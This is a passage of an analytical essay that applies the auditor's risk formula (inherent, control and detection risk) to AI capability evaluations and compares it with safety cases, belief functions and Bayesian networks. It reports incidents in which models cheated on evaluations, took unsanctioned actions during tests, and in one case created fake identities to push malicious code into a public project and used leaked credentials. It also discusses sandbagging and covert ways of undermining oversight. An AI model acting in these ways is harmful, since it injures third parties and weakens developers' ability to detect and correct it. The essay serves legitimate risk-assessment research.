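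Some of these tests could produce a number for the formula. Suppose auditors plant 60 accounts that imitate a particular kind of misuse, and staff close each one before its user obtains anything useful. If the accounts are independent, the auditors can be 95 percent confident that monitoring misses fewer than 5 percent of such accounts. The figure would not apply to attackers who behave differently from the planted accounts.

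Internal auditors may also lack independence, especially in a fast-moving company where the founders hold most of the power. They would need authority to choose their own tests and report failures directly to the board. An outside specialist could also repeat some of the work. Otherwise, the developer would justify releasing its product with its own unchecked estimate of CR.

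## When does multiplying the components give the wrong answer?

Multiplying separate estimates of IR, CR and DR can give an answer several times too low, even if each estimate is right on average. The chain rule always holds, but it requires each factor to be conditional on the ones before it. If three teams each estimate an overall average instead, the product is sure to be right only if the components are independent, meaning that learning one would not change the estimate of another.

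### How correct averages give a wrong product

In an invented example, a developer has a 10 percent chance of having built a model far more capable than its staff expect. For such a model, IR is 0.9, CR is 0.8 and DR is 0.9. For a model about as capable as they expect, all three are 0.2. Out of 10,000 models with these odds:

| | Far more capable than expected | As expected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
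| All models | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Have the ability | 900 | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| Safeguards also fail | 720 | 360 | 1,080 |
| Evaluations also miss the hazard | 648 | 72 | 720 |

The true joint risk is 720 in 10,000, or 0.072. The three teams would report averages of 0.27 for IR, 0.26 for CR and 0.27 for DR. All three averages are correct, but their product is 0.019, about a quarter of the true figure.

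The last column of the table contains the numbers that the chain rule needs. Of the 10,000 models, 2,700 have the ability (0.27). Safeguards fail for 1,080 of those 2,700 (0.40), and evaluations miss 720 of those 1,080 (0.67):

0.27 × 0.40 × 0.67 = 0.072

CR rises from 0.26 to 0.40 because the unexpectedly capable models are a tenth of all models but a third of those with the ability. They also account for two thirds of the models whose safeguards fail and 90 percent of the hazards that get through, so anyone estimating DR should think mainly about them.

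The error carries over to the posterior risk. If the release rests on inability alone, so that CR is 1, and there are no false alarms, the posterior risk after a clean result is 14 percent, whereas calculating it from the averages would give 9 percent.

For two components, the error equals their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together:

Chance of both = average IR × average CR + covariance

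In the example, the joint risk of 0.108 is the product of the averages, 0.070, plus the covariance, 0.038. Covariance can also be negative, which makes the product too high. Suppose a developer tests most thoroughly the models it expects to be dangerous. Half its models have an inherent risk of 0.8 and a detection risk of 0.1, and the other half have an inherent risk of 0.2 and a detection risk of 0.5. If control risk is 1 for every model, the joint risk is 0.09, but the product of the averages is 0.15.

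Someone who knows only the three averages in the main example cannot tell whether multiplying them overstates or understates the joint risk. Depending on how the components are related, the joint risk could be anywhere from 0 to 26 percent.

### The dispute among auditors

Cushing and Loebbecke made this objection to the audit formula in 1983. Prinsloo (2008), in *The Development and Evaluation of Risk-Based Audit Approaches*, describes three links they found between the components. Inherent risk depends on the company's controls, because strict controls and an honest culture prevent errors as well as catch them. Analytical procedures also depend on controls, because an auditor who compares this year's sales with last year's assumes that last year's figures were right and that nobody has adjusted this year's to match. Tests of details work better on the reliable records that good controls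 produce. Cushing and Loebbecke warned that an auditor who ignores these links could accept a much higher risk than intended.

They suggested defining inherent risk as conditional on the quality of the company's controls, and advised auditors to estimate cautiously. Caution helps, but auditors can't tell how much is enough unless they know how strongly the components are linked. In the example above, three equal estimates would have to be about 0.42 each to give the right answer, which is more than 50% above the true averages.

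Leslie replied a year later that the Canadian version of the model already met the objection, because it assessed inherent risk together with preventive controls. Leslie also rejected as a "myth" the idea that inherent risk must be high whenever control risk is high. For example, a maker of two-ton concrete supports has few controls against theft, but theft is unlikely anyway. Managers generally want to keep the chance of error low, so they spend most on controls where they see the most inherent risk. Auditors who assumed that weak controls meant high inherent risk would do too much work on many sound companies.

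The two positions are compatible. Cushing and Loebbecke described how controls affect errors within one company, while Leslie compared companies that face different risks and choose their controls accordingly. Weak controls can make errors more likely in each company even if the companies with the weakest controls face the least risk.

### How auditors judge the components

Defenders of the formula argue that auditors allow for these links in their estimates. Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler (2000), in *The Audit Risk Model*, tested this by asking experienced auditors to assess the component risks for a set of cases. Each earlier assessment substantially improved the prediction of the next one, so the auditors did not seem to judge the components in isolation.

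The same researchers illustrate the principle in Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000). Two firms have identical controls, but firm A is inherently riskier than firm B. An auditor should assign firm A a higher control risk, because the same controls are more likely to let a material misstatement through. They admit this is an oversimplification. If firm A were only more likely to have the same kind of error, its controls would be no more likely to miss that error. Its control risk should be higher only if its errors are more numerous or harder to catch.

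Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, report an experiment with 124 senior auditors and managers. Each assessed eight cases that differed in four inherent risk factors and in the results of tests on the company's controls. These factors affected the assessments of both inherent and control risk, and the two assessments tended to rise together. (The two summaries appear to have swapped the titles of the full papers, so readers should look those up by author.)

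Waller's 1993 study of real audit records, which Prinsloo also reviews, instead found no significant association between auditors' assessments of inherent and control risk. However, the auditors had usually set control risk at its maximum, probably to save work, so their estimates varied too little to show a strong correlation. The result is therefore weak evidence that the underlying risks are independent.

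The experiments only partly support the defenders. They suggest that auditors adjust one estimate in light of another, but nobody knew the true risks, so the experiments cannot show whether auditors adjust by the right amount. An earlier study by Daniel, also in Prinsloo's review, raises some doubt. When auditors assessed the components separately, the product was about 1 percent, but when they judged the overall risk directly, they put it at about 5 percent. Unrecognised links between the components could explain this gap. Daniel recognised that habit could also explain it, since examples in the literature often use 5 percent.

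### What the components share in an AI model

AI developers, like Leslie's managers, tend to put the strongest safeguards where they see the most danger, which should make CR low when IR is high. But this does not help in the cases the formula counts, because developers add no extra safeguards for an ability their evaluations missed.

Greater ability may also raise all three components together. A more capable model is more likely to cross the threshold, and it may be better at getting round safeguards and hiding what it can do. The evidence on concealment is still too limited to quantify this link, but a developer would need a reason to assume it is zero.

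A single cause can both produce harmful behaviour and make a safeguard fail. Anthropic (2026) investigated a hacking evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic later found that new monitors that check the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Other safeguards, including the misuse classifiers on Claude Fable 5, would have stopped it.

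Gaps in a developer's list of threats are another shared cause of failure. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a hazard follows a route to harm that the developer overlooked. Nobody has trained a filter for this route or written a test for it, so safeguards and evaluations both fail. On routes the developer did consider, each fails 20 percent of the time, independently of the other. Overall, each fails 28 percent of the time, and multiplying those two rates gives 7.8 percent, but both actually fail in 13.6 percent of cases.

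The same people may also produce all three estimates. Prinsloo cites Morton and Felix, who pointed out in 1991 that the integrity of a company's managers affects every component of audit risk. Similarly, an AI developer in a hurry may cut short its work on both safeguards and tests, and then judge both too favourably. Having outsiders estimate one component helps less if they start from the developer's list of threats.

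AI evaluators can often switch safeguards off and test the model directly, which makes it easier for them than for auditors to keep evidence about inherent risk separate from evidence about control risk. Auditors have only seen a company operate with its controls in place, so they have to imagine how it would perform without them.

Developers can also reduce the error by naming the shared causes, multiplying separately within each possible situation, and then averaging the results, weighting each by how likely its situation is. This method gives the table's 7.2 percent. The answer still depends on the 10 percent chance of an unexpectedly capable model, which is a judgment. The joint risk would be 4 percent if that chance were 5 percent, and 13.6 percent if it were 20 percent.

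### When follow-up testing overturns an alarm

The formula leaves out the risk that an auditor first rejects misstated accounts and then wrongly accepts them. According to Prinsloo, Kinney argued in 1989 that the formula gives the true audit risk only if every initial rejection leads to error-free accounts.

Extending a sample can cause this problem. Leslie describes an example of Kinney's in which an auditor plans to rely on a control if a sample of 60 cases contains no failures. The auditor finds one failure, checks another 35 cases, finds no more, and accepts the control, because one failure would have been acceptable in a planned sample of 95. If the control fails 5 percent of the time, the original plan would accept it 4.6 percent of the time. Allowing the auditor to extend the sample after one failure raises this to 7 percent.

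Leslie agreed with the arithmetic but thought it missed the point. If the auditor checked another 5,000 cases and found no more failures, the evidence would obviously be better than 60 clean cases, yet the calculated risk would still be slightly higher than under the original plan. Bayesian methods avoid this paradox because their results don't depend on how the auditor divides up the sample. They can be used to decide what to believe about a particular control, but DR describes how often a whole procedure misses a hazard, so it has to include every way the procedure can produce a clean result.

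AI evaluators often have good reason to doubt a result that flags a model as hazardous. For example, AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so an apparent success may not reflect the skill the test was meant to measure. Suppose an evaluation flags 80 percent of hazardous models, but follow-up wrongly clears one in ten of those flagged. Detection risk (DR) is then 28 percent instead of 20 percent.

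### Several hazards at once

The formula deals with one hazard at a time, but a model can have several. If six independent hazards each have a 5 percent chance of being present and undetected, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.95^6, or 26 percent. To keep that combined chance at 5 percent, the developer would have to reduce the chance for each hazard to about 0.85 percent.

Shared causes affect this total differently. If the six hazards always occur together, the chance of at least one is only 5 percent, but the public then faces all six at once. If they never occur together, that chance is 30 percent. When components are linked, multiplying their averages can miss most of the risk, whereas positive links between hazards make it less likely that any hazard goes undetected but more likely that several do.

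Cushing and Loebbecke noted that auditors face the same problem in every audit. They gather evidence on individual claims but give one opinion on the accounts as a whole, and the formula includes no method for getting from one to the other. Prinsloo reports their suggestion that auditors set an acceptable risk at each level of detail. For an AI developer, this would mean setting an acceptable risk for the whole release, then dividing it among the hazards.

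Dividing it sensibly requires assessing each hazard separately. In Leslie's example of two companies, securities are easy to steal but easy to value, because independent services publish their prices. Concrete supports are hard to steal but can be complicated to value, since the maker may buy special steel by the kilogram in a foreign currency and must add freight and duty. A model can likewise be good at hacking and poor at guiding laboratory work. Yet Waller found that auditors gave similar risks to different claims about the same account, even though misstatement rates varied between those claims.

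### Hazards that nobody listed

Leaving a hazard out of the total has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, looked for gaps of this kind in public benchmarks. They used an AI model to compare 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the abilities and tendencies listed in the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. These are the results for some of the abilities most relevant to severe harm:

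| Ability | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues also grouped related abilities and tendencies into broader risks. By this measure, 1.7 percent of the questions were relevant to these four kinds of weapons, 0.8 percent to cyberattacks and 0.4 percent to loss of control over AI. Even these figures overstate how much the questions test these risks. Of the 844 questions counted towards loss of control, 813 concerned misalignment with human intent, and most of those tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

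The zeros may not be exact, because the AI model may have overlooked a few relevant questions. On a sample labelled by experts, it found only 76 percent of the abilities the experts had identified. More importantly, the study did not include the dangerous capability evaluations that developers run themselves, so the figures do not measure how much those evaluations miss. The figures do matter for evaluations that only compare models' scores on standard question sets, because a developer that relied on these six sets would learn almost nothing directly about the abilities in the table.

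The code of practice at least lists those abilities, but developers can also overlook a hazard entirely. Before the incident with Mythos 5, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its intended scope. It has since added such a test, but thinks other gaps probably remain. The hazard was a tendency to act recklessly, which a test of hacking skill alone would not measure.

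Developers sometimes draw conclusions about what they have not found. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", in a passage that Redwood Research quotes. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before using the model more widely inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged in its risk update that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic had more evidence than the review by the time it published the update, but the late appearance of this behaviour is a reason to doubt that a short period of testing can rule out unknown tendencies.

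A developer could add an allowance for unlisted hazards. In the six-hazard example, an independent allowance of 10 percent would raise the combined risk from 26 to 34 percent. The developer cannot estimate that allowance from tests of the listed hazards, although a record of hazards discovered only after earlier releases might give a rough guide.

### How bad the hazard would be

A probability does not include the size of the harm. If one hazard would kill ten people and another would kill a million, the formula can give the same 1 percent risk for both, even though the expected number of deaths is 0.1 for the first and 10,000 for the second.

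Severity may depend on the same causes as the other components, so multiplying the joint risk by an average severity doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose that in the worked case an undetected hazard does ten units of harm if the model is unexpectedly capable and one unit otherwise. The true expected harm is 0.66 units (0.0648 × 10 + 0.0072 × 1). Average severity across all models is 1.9 units, and multiplying it by the product of the three averages gives 0.036 units. This is about 18 times too low, compared with about four times before severity was included.

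Cushing and Loebbecke favoured a fuller model for auditing that could include the size of an error, the cost of each procedure and the loss from a wrong decision. Prinsloo's review suggests that such a model would be hard to build. Kinney had proposed one in 1975, but limited it to one essential control and two alternative tests for a single account. It also left out management override and collusion, and Kinney thought a complete model of audit planning might be impossible.

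### Changes after release

IR, CR and DR describe a model at a particular time, and all three can change after its release. A clean result applies to the version that evaluators tested. AISI has suggested testing again after significant changes, such as a major model update or a new tool linked to the model. A tool may give the model a new ability, and an update may weaken its safeguards.

Small risks accumulate over repeated updates. If each update has an independent 2 percent chance of introducing a hazard that nobody notices, the chance that at least one of 12 updates does so is 22 percent. A developer that calculated the risk only once, before release, would leave out the risk from these updates.

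Users who have a model's weights can also change it. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard but might not withstand fine-tuning. Filtering lowers IR, but fine-tuning that restores the ability raises it again. By then, the developer has finished its calculation and no longer controls the model.

### Harm caused by testing

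The formula counts only the harm that a model might do after its release, so it omits any harm that evaluators cause while testing it. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse classifiers to see the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

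In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring detected suspicious traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff contained the incident within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

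The exercise was unusual because a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task, and because nobody had told the models not to use the internet in this way. But some agents went beyond the task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and files online that later agents found and used. A statistical bound that treats such runs as independent trials would overstate the evidence.

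Anthropic's incidents did affect real systems. Mythos 5 published harmful code on PyPI, a public library that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Anthropic had intended the test to run without internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open.

More testing lowers DR but creates more chances for such accidents. In the AISI exercise, 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs included unsanctioned actions. A tester needs 299 runs to have a 95 percent chance of catching an ability that succeeds 1 percent of the time. At the AISI exercise's rate, about 60 of those runs would include unsanctioned actions. Few of those 60 would necessarily do harm, and better containment should reduce the number.

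A developer can compare the two kinds of harm. Extra runs are worthwhile, leaving aside their cost, if:

r × reduction in DR × harm from an undetected hazard > extra runs × chance of an accident per run × harm from an accident

Suppose r is 0.2, and a developer considers increasing the number of independent runs from 299 to 459, which would reduce the sampling part of DR from 5 to 1 percent. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful accident, the extra runs are worthwhile only if an undetected hazard would do more than 20 times as much harm as an accident. A hazard that could kill thousands of people would easily meet this test if accidents were minor, but the comparison is much closer if an accident could also be catastrophic.

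Similarly, outside evaluators with more access to a model may find hazards that the developer missed, but their access also creates risks. The British defence and security research institute RUSI (2026) worked with 39 experts to map the risks of different kinds of evaluation and access, and ways to reduce them.

After its incident, AISI decided to tighten network controls, monitor tests as they run, and require an active justification for internet access. These precautions make testing safer, but they could raise DR. A model that can't download the tools a real attacker would use may fail a task it could complete outside the test.

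## How is remaining risk stated now, and what could replace the formula?

Developers usually describe in words the risk that remains after testing, without giving a joint or posterior probability. Anthropic's risk reports are a useful example because outside evaluators have reviewed several of them and published the results.

### Risk ratings in words

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

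Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the August rating with a series of graded claims about misalignment, which roughly means a model acting in ways that its developer and other reasonable people would object to:

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood or expected harm | Chance that Anthropic mitigates catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is "low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown and severe, in many situations | "Very unlikely" to exist | "Somewhat likely" |
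| Unknown and severe, in particular situations | Expected harm is "low" | "Likely" |

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic splits each kind of risk into the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm left unmitigated. This resembles the audit formula, but it adds a term for severity and has no separate term for what evaluations miss. Mowshowitz accepts the split as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms.

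Readers can't multiply the grades, because different readers may attach different numbers to them. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 percent and "somewhat likely" to mean 80 percent would put the chance of unmitigated harm at 0.2 percent (0.01 × 0.20). A reader who takes them to mean 5 and 55 percent would put it at 2.25 percent (0.05 × 0.45), about 11 times as high.

A single grade can also combine a judgment about how high the risk is with one about how certain the assessor is. Anthropic's arguments pointed to a "very low" risk from the kinds of misalignment in the table, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. A reader can't tell from the rating alone how much of the change reflects more danger and how much reflects weaker evidence.

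Statements that a developer "cannot rule out" an ability have a similar problem. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed a weapons threshold, though it had not established that the model had done so. The decision was cautious, but a developer could make the same statement about a model with a 2 percent or a 60 percent chance of being over the threshold.

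Ratings also depend on what the developer believes about its safeguards, which may be wrong. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that filters against help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, adds that after finding the gap, Anthropic retroactively changed an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons to a worse one. During those eleven months, control risk (CR) for the contractors' chats was higher than the company believed.

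### What outside reviewers found

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of a model automating research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

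METR reviewed the August report twice, with different levels of access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their October review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarized that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

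METR also had extensive private data for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The review agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The disagreement was partly about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's threshold refers to progress at twice the pace before AI assistance. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated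 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

If an estimate of 1.97 has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2, there is a 44 percent chance that the true figure is above 2. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" would fairly describe the central estimate, but it would be a poor guide to whether the company had crossed the threshold.

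The public still can't fully check METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### What the European code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer than these ratings to asking for the three components separately. Developers who sign it agree to decide in advance what level of each serious risk they will accept, and to include a safety margin. The margin must allow for uncertainty about the sources of risk (such as abilities that improve after the assessment), the assessment itself (such as poor elicitation), and safeguards (such as users getting round them). These three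 uncertainties correspond roughly to inherent, detection and control risk.

The code also requires evaluators to use state-of-the-art methods to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. Developers must justify their decisions to the EU's AI Office, describe the margins they used, and identify foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail.

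But the code does not set the size of the margin or require a probability, so two developers could both comply while accepting very different chances of missing a hazard. It does suggest that developers can consider how accurate similar assessments have been, which could help. A record of how often later tests overturned clean results would be direct evidence about detection risk (DR), at least for the hazards that came to light.

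### Evidence before audits

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because the companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or disprove. Cotra also says that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI.

Cotra asks for more evidence rather than better-structured claims from companies. The evidence would come from the companies and from outside investigators, who would form hypotheses about risk and look for creative ways to test them. They would publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that readers could reach their own conclusions.

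Cotra gives three reasons for publishing it. Competing companies could learn one another's safety methods in enough detail to try them. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra accepts that publication will have limits. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which Cotra worked on, included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code.

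The argument is strongest for loss of control, where researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. It is weaker for a narrow biological hazard, because evaluators can define the event and run a trial. Even there, Cotra's point applies to the audit formula, because if a developer published a DR of 20 percent without the evidence behind it, readers would have a precise claim they couldn't check.

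### A biology evaluation in the audit formula

An invented evaluation can show what the alternatives to the formula would add. A developer wants to release a model to the public without special biological safeguards. The hazard, as defined earlier, is that the model doubles biology-trained users' chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure within six months. In a trial using a harmless substitute procedure, participants with the model do only slightly better than those with the internet alone.

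Before the trial, the developer put the chance of a hazard at 30 percent. It expected the trial to miss 20 percent of hazardous models and never flag a safe one. CR is 1, because the case for release relies only on the model's inability. The joint risk is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent, and the posterior risk after the clean result is 0.06 / 0.76, or about 8 percent.

A reader who disagrees with an input can recalculate. If the prior chance of a hazard was 60 percent, the posterior is 23 percent. If the original prior is kept but the trial would miss only 10 percent of hazardous models, the posterior falls from 8 to 4 percent. But the figures don't show why the developer chose a miss rate of 20 percent, or what discovery should lead it to change that estimate.

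### The same evaluation as a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it, and evidence at the bottom.

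For the invented evaluation, the main claim is that the model does not create the hazard. It depends on four narrower claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The substitute procedure is no harder than the dangerous one | Specialists compared the two step by step | Someone finds an easier way to do the dangerous procedure |
| Participants used the model at least as well as real novices would | Participants had training, better tools and ample time | Novices do better in a repeat trial with different instructions |
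| The model did its best | Training on correct demonstrations did not raise its score | The model's internal records show that it planned to fail |
| Better methods will not close the gap within six months | Newer methods raised older models' scores only slightly | New software raises those scores by more than the safety margin |

The table shows readers what the developer is relying on and where to look for mistakes. A biologist could challenge the comparison of procedures without estimating a probability, and the developer would know which discoveries should trigger another test. However, the table doesn't show whether the main claim is 70 or 99 percent likely to be true.

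Feakins and colleagues think many safety cases for AI depart too far from established practice. One published example cites test evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, but doesn't explain why the evidence supports the claim. In the table above, the specialists' comparison supports the first claim only if the specialists know what makes the dangerous procedure difficult. A full safety case would also have to argue that they do.

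They also criticise developers for arguing that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers test their planes, but their case for safety also rests on careful decisions throughout design. A clean evaluation gives an AI developer only the testing part of such a case. To build the rest, the developer in the example could show how it filtered weapons information out of the training data and explain how it will keep checking the model until it is withdrawn.

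A safety case can also become a bureaucratic exercise in confirming a decision the developer has already made, which Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety". They cite Greenblatt's related objection that safety cases harm developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This works only if the developer begins the safety case before it knows which conclusion it wants.

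### The same evaluation as a belief function

A probability of 50 percent can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there isn't any. With belief functions, an analyst can distinguish these cases by dividing a total of 1 between support for a claim, support against it, and an uncommitted part. Balanced evidence might give 0.5 for and 0.5 against, while complete ignorance leaves the whole 1 uncommitted. The "plausibility" of a hazard is the support for it plus the uncommitted part.

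Srivastava and Mock apply this theory to auditing in *Audit Risk Formula with Mixed Evidence*. They explain that Srivastava and Shafer had earlier reinterpreted each risk in the audit formula as a plausibility. An inherent risk of 1 then means that the nature of the account gives the auditor no evidence that it is free of error. It no longer implies that an error is certain, which was the awkward consequence Leslie pointed out.

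The earlier version allowed only favourable evidence. Srivastava and Mock extended it to evidence on both sides, using a method called Dempster's rule. For two pieces of evidence, let a be the support for a claim, b the support against it, and u the uncommitted part:

K = (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) + (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂) − u₁u₂

Combined support for = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / K

Combined support against = 1 − (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂) / K

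Combined uncommitted = u₁u₂ / K

K rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the biology example, the claim is that the model is safe. If the trial would catch 80 percent of hazards, the clean result gives 0.8 in favour of the claim and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. The developer's prior adds 0.7 for and 0.3 against. The table shows the result, and what happens if the developer admits that some of these figures are guesses:

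| What the developer commits to | For safety | For a hazard | Uncommitted | Range for a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole prior | 92% | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| Half the prior | 85% | 3% | 11% | 3–15% |
| No prior | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0–20% |
| Half the prior, with 0.5 from the trial instead of 0.8 | 65% | 8% | 27% | 8–35% |

When the developer commits to the whole prior, the method gives the same 8 percent as Bayes' rule. The other rows also show how much of the answer the developer is unwilling to commit to. The developer could then replace "Low because of increased uncertainty" with two statements, one about the evidence for a hazard and one about the lack of evidence.

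The ranges are easy to misread, though. With no prior, the plausibility of a hazard is 20 percent, but the posterior risk can be higher. If the prior chance of a hazard was 90 percent, the posterior is 64 percent. Similarly, a developer that commits to half the prior allows for a prior chance between 15 and 65 percent. Bayes' rule turns those limits into posteriors of 3 and 27 percent, a wider range than the 3 to 15 percent in the table. Publishing the posterior for a range of priors, as suggested earlier, avoids this problem.

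Dempster's rule can also hide a contradiction. Suppose one test assigns 0.95 to safety, another assigns 0.95 to a hazard, and each leaves the rest uncommitted. The combined result assigns 0.49 to each and leaves less than 0.03 uncommitted. A reader might think the evidence is plentiful and evenly balanced, when one test is probably wrong. The developer should report the conflict as well as the result.

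Belief functions are more useful for combining several claims, for which the audit formula has no method. Srivastava and Mock treat accounts as sound only if every claim about them is true. They multiply the support for each claim to get the support for the accounts as a whole. To get the support against the whole, they subtract the support against each claim from 1, multiply the results, and subtract that product from 1.

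Suppose the evidence gives each of the four claims in the safety case 90 percent for, 3 percent against and 7 percent uncommitted. The main claim then has 66 percent for, 11 percent against and 23 percent uncommitted, so the argument as a whole is much weaker than any of the four claims. The calculation treats the evidence for each claim as independent, which would be wrong if the same specialists supplied all of it.

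### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can include the links between components that multiplying separate averages leaves out. It is a diagram in which points represent uncertain events and arrows show which events affect the probability of others. The analyst gives each event a probability for every combination of outcomes of the events with arrows leading to it.

In the earlier example, a developer may have built a far more capable model than its staff expected. The network has arrows from unexpected capability to the dangerous ability, the failure of safeguards and the missed hazard. With these arrows, it gives the correct joint risk.

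A network also lets evidence about one component change the estimate of another. In that example, if the release relies on inability, a model with a clean result still has a 14 percent chance of having the dangerous ability. Suppose testers then break the model's general refusal training. They can do this with 80 percent of the unexpectedly capable models and 20 percent of the others, whether or not the model has the dangerous ability. The break makes it more likely that this model is unexpectedly capable, which raises the chance that it has the ability from 14 to 32 percent without another capability test.

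This network needs seven probabilities, while the formula needs three, and someone has to decide where the arrows go. If the developer leaves out an important shared cause, the network will be wrong in the same way as the simple product.

The first claim about misalignment in Anthropic's August report is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Mowshowitz notes that, by Anthropic's own account, many of the report's other claims would fail if this one were false. A network with arrows between these claims would show how much the overall rating depends on the first one.

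There is some reason to doubt Anthropic's ability to notice problems. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, and that the company discovered this and the resulting hacks only through a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. This should lower confidence in any claim that the company would have seen a problem, though it is not evidence that the models concealed anything.

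### Keeping the scores separate

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue against combining scores at all. They tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse and reported three results for each: what the model knows, how well it withstands repeated attempts to get harmful answers, and how usable its answers are when it complies. They reported the last result together with how often the model did not comply.

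The three scores were only moderately correlated (0.33 to 0.56). Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in their defences, and models with strong defences did not give less usable answers once someone got past them. A reader who saw only the total could not distinguish a model with extensive knowledge and strong defences from one with little knowledge and weak defences, although the first would be far more dangerous if its weights were stolen.

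Jin and colleagues also say that adding the scores together would be meaningless because they have different units. This objection doesn't apply to the audit formula itself, since IR, CR and DR are all probabilities, but it does mean that a test score can't be entered in the formula as if it were a probability. For example, their automated judge gave defence scores 23.8 points higher than human experts did, on a 100-point scale, and harm scores 18.4 points higher. It ranked the models in broadly the same order as the experts, so Jin and colleagues used it for comparison and not to measure absolute risk.

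Separate scores leave the release decision to the reader. If one model scores higher on knowledge and another has weaker defences, the scores don't show which is riskier. A developer eventually has to decide whether the overall risk is acceptable, which means combining the scores, even if it doesn't write down how.

### Grading the audit instead of the model

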